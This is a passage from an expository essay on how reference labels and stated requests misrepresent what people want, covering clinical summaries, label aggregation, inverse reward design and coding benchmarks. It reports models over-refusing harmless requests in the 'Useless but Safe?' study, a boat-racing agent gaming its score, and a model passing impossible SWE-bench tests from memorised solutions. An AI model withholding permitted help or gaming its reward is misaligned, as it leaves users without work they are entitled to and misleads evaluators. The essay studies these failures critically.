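A better test is to change the references and keep the model the same. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Two final-year medical students compared each summary with one section of that patient's notes and found 286 unsupported or contradicted facts in total. Many were probably true, since doctors know things that appear elsewhere in the records or that nobody wrote down.

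The team trained one copy of Llama 2 on the original summaries and another on the same summaries with those facts removed or replaced. On 20 new cases, the first copy averaged 2.60 such facts per summary and the second 1.55. Both omitted about the same number of key facts. In one example, the first copy's summary included an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to a dose that the notes did not support. Twenty cases are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and cleaning the training summaries did not eliminate the problem.

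The problem persists with newer models and a newer source of labels, clinicians' corrections to notes drafted by language models. Developers could train the next model on the corrected notes. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from 30,000 medical visits and estimated that over 45% of the corrected notes contained at least one edit that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician may have added something the patient said after the recording stopped.

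Those notes were confidential, so the team simulated corrections on public hospital records. GPT-5.5 revised drafts by three small models to match real clinicians' summaries, and the team trained each model on the revised versions of its own drafts. Qwen 2.5's score for matching the medical terms in the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.253 to 0.380, but its accuracy relative to the patient's notes fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. The other two models changed in the same directions. A developer who measured only similarity to the clinicians' summaries would have seen a clear improvement.

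When the team reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the notes. Faithfulness rose steadily as the team removed more of those edits, which is good evidence that the edits caused the models to invent content. The main weakness is that GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and chose which to reverse, although the main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 chose instead. The researchers also have ties to Abridge, a company that makes this kind of software.

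A model can also learn from references what to omit and how certain to sound. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy, though a short note can reasonably leave some out. One note turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis, which is harder to defend.

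### Combining labels into one hidden answer

Researchers with several labels for each text often want to combine them into one. A majority vote is the simplest way, but it gives careless labellers as much influence as careful ones. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method that estimates how often each observer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answers. They developed it for patient records, where several doctors may have asked a patient the same question.

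The method starts with provisional answers, such as majority votes. It uses them to estimate how often each labeller gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It then uses those rates to revise the provisional answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The probability of each possible true answer is proportional to

how common that answer is × the chance of each labeller's response if it is true

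In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through a case in which a word has two senses. Labellers A and B choose sense 1, and C chooses sense 2.

| | If sense 1 is right | If sense 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| How common the sense is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that A chooses sense 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that B chooses sense 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that C chooses sense 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
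| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Sense 1 won the vote, but its probability is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, because sense 1 is rare, A and B often choose it wrongly, and C seldom misses it. The method also gives no weight to a labeller who clicks without reading, because that person's response is equally likely whichever sense is right.

All this depends on each item having one true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies another key assumption, that labellers' responses are independent given the true answer. If one labeller gets an item wrong, another must be no more likely to make the same mistake.

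Both assumptions fail for the car post. The owner reports relief and three readers report annoyance. Suppose the two feelings are equally common, and the method has estimated that readers are right 90% of the time and writers 60%. The products are

relief: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.0003

annoyance: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.1458

The method returns annoyance with 99.8% confidence. But both answers can be right, because the owner answered a question about a feeling and the readers in effect judged the wording. Three readers provide little more evidence about the feeling than one would, because none of them knew about the crash.

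The reliability estimates could result from the same mistake. Readers outnumber the writer and tend to agree with one another, so the method takes their shared answer as the truth and counts the writer's different answers as errors. Assuming that the writer is always right would recover the relief, but the method would then rate the readers as unreliable for noticing the annoyance in the text.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, shows how the method can erase disagreement even among readers. Kohli applied it to two collections in which dozens of people had judged whether each item was safe or unsafe. The method gave more than 99% confidence to its answer for 92% of the items in one collection and 98% in the other. It also estimated that people recognised safe items only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli thinks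 the method treated a legitimate minority view as incompetence, but concedes that this interpretation assumes the disagreement was worth preserving. Someone who thinks each item is either safe or unsafe could defend the method's confident answers.

The method remains a good choice when everyone answers the same factual question, such as whether a trial met its primary outcome.

### Keeping both labels

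The alternative is to store the writer's label and each reader's label separately, along with the question each person answered and when they answered it. Plank urges researchers to release individual labels with details such as who gave each label and how long it took. Plank also observes that most papers proposing ways to learn from varied labels still test their models against a single gold answer, which wastes much of the benefit.

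Collecting both kinds of label is affordable on a modest scale. *CAREBench* paid £4.20 for each writer's annotation and £1.68 for each outsider's, so a story with its writer's label and five outsiders' labels cost £12.60. The whole project cost about £9,000 for 1,000 stories, 500 of which had both kinds of label.

The number of readers needed depends on the purpose. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people on whether the second sentence followed from the first. Ten labels per pair gave a model about 90% of the possible improvement in predicting how people's answers would divide. Learning which pairs people disagreed about most took 20 to 50 labels. Other tasks may need different numbers, but the three readers that many emotion studies use are probably too few for either purpose.

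A model can have one output for the writer's answer and another for the readers', each scored separately. System A might see only the text, while system B also sees the writer's earlier posts.

| | Matches writers | Matches readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| System B | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |

A has the higher average, although B is much better at identifying what writers felt. B's lower score against readers may simply reflect information the readers never had.

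Some datasets need a third column for an independent standard. For a trial, this column would record whether the primary outcome was significant. For a summary, it would mark which claims the source supports, so that a researcher could train a model on those claims without changing the writer's version.

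## What the evidence implies for specifying what a user wants

When a user writes a request to an AI assistant, the user is the author. A developer who trains or tests the assistant needs a gold label for what the user wanted, and the user is the obvious person to ask. But "what the user wants" has several meanings, and users are better judges of some than of others.

### Five things a user can want

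Suppose the owner of the dented car types, "Book my brother the cheapest driving lessons in town." Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several goals an assistant could pursue for a person. For this request, five of them each lead to a different booking.

| What the assistant follows | What it books | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | An hour on a driving simulator | It is the cheapest driving lesson in town. |
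| The intention | The cheapest lessons in a real car | The owner never thought of simulators. |
| The preference shown by behaviour | The school with the best reviews | The owner has always chosen by reviews, whatever the price. |
| The preference the owner would have if informed | An instructor who specialises in drivers who have had a crash | The owner does not know about her, but would choose her. |
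| The owner's interests | Nothing this month | The owner is behind with the rent. |

Few people want an assistant to follow instructions completely literally. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a program that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and circled endlessly collecting points without ever finishing the race. Following the user's intention avoids such results, but people can intend something harmful or base their intentions on wrong information.

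Behaviour gives an assistant plenty of data, but the same behaviour fits many goals. A user may choose an option because they trust its reviews or only because the website listed it first. Past choices are also poor evidence of what someone wants in rare situations such as emergencies. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they could reasonably ask for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from choices are not enough, since a person can click on a link without benefiting from it.

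An informed preference corrects for ignorance, but somebody has to work out what the person would choose, and a fully informed person can still want to do harm. People agree more about basic interests such as health and security, but stealing might be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore adds a sixth goal, values, which is what the assistant morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it. He favours principles that let the user direct the assistant within moral limits.

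Of the five goals in the table, the user has privileged access only to the intention. Anyone can read the instruction, and a record of past purchases is more reliable than the user's memory of them. Users can't report an informed preference while they lack the information. A friend or a debt adviser may judge the user's interests better than the user does, much as friends were better judges of intelligence in Vazire's study. A dataset that labels the user's answer "what the user wants" therefore mixes strong evidence about the intention with weak evidence about the other goals.

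### A stated goal as evidence of the true one

People who state a goal usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to infer the true goal from the stated one. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, to make the robot reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so her formula gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that maximises the score may drive into it.

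Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. There was no lava where she tested the robot, so a formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer from her formula that she is indifferent to lava.

The method assumes that an author tends to choose a stated goal that works well in the situations the author has in mind:

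P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in those situations, judged by the true goal. The number β measures the author's competence. At β = 0 the author picks a stated goal at random, and as β grows the author almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)

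where P(true goal) is how likely that goal seemed before the author stated anything.

In the driving lessons example, suppose the owner was thinking of only two ordinary driving schools, one cheaper and the other better reviewed, and could have asked for "the cheapest" or "the best reviewed". Let V be 1 if the request leads to the school the owner truly wants and 0 if it leads to the other, and let β be 2. An owner who truly wants the lowest price asks for the cheapest with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. An owner who truly wants the best reviews asks for the cheapest by mistake with probability 0.12. If three true goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the request changes their probabilities as follows.

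| True goal | Chance of asking for "the cheapest" | Probability before the request | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, even on a simulator | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Lowest price in a real car | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Best reviews | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The request makes it unlikely that the owner cares most about reviews. It provides no evidence about simulators, because the two goals that differ on simulators lead to the same school in the situation the owner imagined. The assistant can only use its prior knowledge to tell those goals apart, and most people would consider the real car much more likely from the start.

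If the assistant then discovers that the simulator is slightly cheaper than any car, it should still book the car. That costs an owner who would accept a simulator a few pounds, but a simulator would be useless to an owner who wants a real car. The robots in the paper's experiments used a similar rule, choosing the route with the best worst-case outcome across several possible true goals. They entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The method worked less well when a program first sorted the terrain into known types, because it was harder for the robot to infer the true goal from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain.

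Those experiments used simulated maps, and the researchers supplied the reward functions. They show that the inference can help when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether people state goals the way the formula assumes. A cautious robot that avoids unfamiliar things would also avoid good ones, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

### Where the competent author fails

The formula allows authors to make mistakes, but it assumes that the mistakes are random and become rarer as they become more costly. Suppose instead that owners who want the best-reviewed school ask for the cheapest 70% of the time, because they are embarrassed to seem extravagant. The probability that this owner wants the best reviews is then

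0.70 / (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.70) = 0.28

rather than 0.06. An assistant that used the standard formula would be far too confident, and further requests from the same embarrassed owner would make it more so. It is the same trouble as with spun trial reports, where more data only made a model surer of the authors' bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors of this kind to future work.

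The method also requires knowing which situations the author had in mind. The robot had Alice's test map, but an assistant has to guess that the owner wasn't thinking of simulators.

Omissions are especially easy to misread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret "Some of the apples are red". Listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. But the research on e-mail and ambiguous sentences found that people overestimate how much of their meaning gets across. An owner may not mention that the lessons are for a nervous driver because it seems obvious, so the assistant should not conclude from the omission that the brother's nerves don't matter.

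### Impulses and considered preferences

What people do might be a better guide for an assistant than their stated goals, but behaviour can mislead too. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats almost a whole bowl of crisps, leaving the host to wonder whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away.

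Their model describes someone who views a series of items, such as videos, on a website. The person has a considered self, which weighs up the visit, and an impulsive self, which only reacts to the latest item. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
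- p is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to view another.

The considered self stays interested for 1 / (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps the person there for another p / (1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes W. So

expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the considered self avoids the website altogether. The table applies the formulas with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

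| Website | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Triggers impulses | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Triggers more impulses | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Triggers still more | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes raise the number of items viewed from 5 to 6, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A company that counts only items viewed cannot tell these changes apart. If it keeps increasing p because the count keeps rising, the count suddenly drops to zero when the user gives up the website. In the last row, a visit would have lasted 8 items and left the user 0.5 worse off.

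Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from treating behaviour as a record of preference, so better motives alone wouldn't prevent it.

They suggest that a company ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they did. It can also insert a pause and count how many people leave, since a pause gives them a chance to reconsider, or count how many people visit at all. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a small survey can show whether longer visits go with greater satisfaction, and so whether the company can learn from the clicks. Similarly, Bing uses searchers' labels to choose the model that grades results in bulk.

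The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit it to data from real users. They also assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but people's considered answers can be distorted too. A person might tell a survey that they want more documentaries because it sounds better than wanting more gossip. In the driving lessons case, the owner's habit of paying more for well-reviewed options could be a weakness they are trying to overcome, or better evidence of what they value than the word "cheapest".

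### What counts as fixing a bug

Software is a useful test of these ideas because people can run a program and see whether it does what someone asked for. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its problems from open-source projects. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. A developer later resolved the issue by changing the code. A model receives the issue and the code from before that change, then writes its own change. It passes if its change satisfies the tests that came with the developer's change, which the model can't see, and breaks nothing that worked before.

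The issue is the request, and the developer's tests serve as the gold label. But the person who reports an issue often isn't the one who resolves it, so the tests may record how one developer chose to solve the problem rather than what the reporter wanted.

In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem in the audit.

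| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution does not need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the request does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% |

In one problem, a user wants a tool that draws diagrams of programs to show type hints in them, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a model could do everything the user asked and still fail. In another, the developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three even though the request describes only one.

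The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that were hard for its model, and these are bound to include impossible ones. OpenAI found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may include more. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But its examples are easy to check, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

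These faults are examples of what Harvey and colleagues call impossibility, because the request lacks information needed to pass the tests. A model can still pass if its training data included the developer's solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the request did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such an option. High scores on such problems are evidence of memory rather than skill at working out what a user wants.

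### Whether the maintainer would accept the change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, replaces the old tests with the standard of whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately short, so models have to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would.

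Maintainers divide their criteria into those that would block a change and those that only affect its quality. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. To avoid rejecting good work, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the official one and checks that it passes. For some tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to details such as function names. With this step, many of the solutions that SWE-bench rejected would have passed.

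In one task, a maintainer asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, to handle every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user of the program would see no difference. But if the maintainers later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The maintainer treats this as a reason to reject Claude's change.

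That criterion is also an author label, and the request doesn't state it. But a careful programmer could work it out, which isn't true of "get_annotation", because a single function for warnings has little point if half of each warning bypasses it. A fair test of whether a model understands a request should include only the parts of the author's intention that a careful reader could recover from the text and its context. This resembles Levinson's standard for literature, except that here the maintainer can still object that the careful reader got it wrong.

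Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, covers more projects and kinds of work than version 1.1, and its official solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. In Cognition's experience with its own coding agent, models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated limits. The scores are consistent with that, but they also reflect ordinary programming errors, so they don't measure how often a model misreads a request.

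Cognition sells coding tools and keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, which prevents models from memorising them but also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than a rival benchmark, but they use the figure inconsistently, in one place for only bad solutions that pass and in another for all wrong verdicts. A maintainer's standard also suits some users better than others, since someone who needs a program to run only once has no reason to care how easy it will be to modify later.

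### When to ask a question

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask, but questions take up the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should ask only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the question. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list possible intentions and estimate how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers and compares the result of asking with that of acting at once.

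Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the brother wants lessons at the weekend. The right booking is worth 10 points to the owner and the wrong one is worth 0. The owner loses 1 point by answering a question or correcting a mistake.

| | Booking cannot be changed | Booking can be changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Book the weekend now | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7 |

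The assistant is equally uncertain in both columns, but it should ask only if the booking is final. Every question takes the owner some effort, while correcting a booking that isn't final takes effort only when the assistant is wrong. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" would treat both columns the same.

In a test with household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6% better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as they reasoned more, so more reasoning doesn't by itself make an assistant check its guesses.

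The "users" in these tests were language models given a written statement of what they wanted. Real users may not have decided what they want, or may answer carelessly, as some of the chatbot users who clicked through surveys probably did. Asking real people could therefore help less.

Developers' published rules for their models combine several of Gabriel's goals. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct models to consider the intent behind a request as well as its wording, and to state their assumptions or ask when a request is unclear. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for interpreting requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It distinguishes the user's immediate request from their deeper goal and from standards they would not think to mention, and also covers their long-term wellbeing and right to make their own decisions.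 For example, if a user wants one bug fixed, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them, since the user probably wants the whole program to work. These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, not of how their models behave.

### Accepting or correcting the user's account

The case for deferring to users is strongest when they explain their purpose, because they know it and the assistant does not. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course. For each request, the researchers wrote a checklist of the harmless information a user with that purpose would need.

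| What the models received | Share of the checklist covered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| The request with its purpose | 25.1% to 72.1% |
| A conversation in which the user explains the purpose | 37.0% to 75.2% |
| A conversation in which the user only objects, rephrases or stalls | 15.3% to 49.6% |

Models therefore left out information that they had and the user could properly use. The last two rows show that the explanation helped beyond the extra chances to answer that any longer conversation provides.

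The researchers had decided in advance that every purpose was harmless. Someone with a bad purpose could type the same explanation, and the model would have no way to tell. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most harmful answer in each conversation was also rated 0.6 to 2.4 points more harmful than the first when users explained themselves, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 points when they did not. Deferring to the user is easy to justify only when a false explanation could do little damage.

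The case for correcting users rests on facts they have overlooked. In *PACE*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) created 3,249 requests for an assistant that holds about 2,000 facts about each user. Many look reasonable but conflict with the assistant's stored facts. For example, a user asks for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend who is recorded as allergic to shellfish. Asking what the user meant would not help, because the user did mean a seafood restaurant.

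Standard search methods performed poorly at finding the facts that mattered, which often had no obvious connection to the request. A language model generated the users, facts and requests, though people agreed with 93.3% of its judgments about which requests conflicted with the facts. The dataset treats refusing and suggesting an alternative as the ideal response to a conflict. That seems too strong in some cases, since the file may be out of date, or the friend may already have agreed to order something else.

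Often the assistant can supply the missing fact and leave the decision to the user. Once the owner of the dented car hears about the instructor who specialises in drivers who have had a crash, the assistant no longer needs to guess what an informed owner would prefer, because the owner can choose. The assistant might also mention the rent, if it knows about it, but the owner may reasonably decide that the brother's confidence is worth a late payment.

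Information helps less when someone already knows they will regret watching another hour of videos. They may do better to set a limit in advance, which the assistant can enforce when they are tempted to keep watching. The assistant is still following the user's own account of what they want, but it relies on the account they gave before the temptation arose. Users' approval of a flattering answer is likewise a poor guide to what they want, because the flattery influences their judgment.

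Users also cannot settle matters that mainly affect someone else. A person who asks for a seafood restaurant is the best authority on what they meant, and perhaps on what they would enjoy, but they cannot settle whether the restaurant suits a friend who is allergic to seafood.
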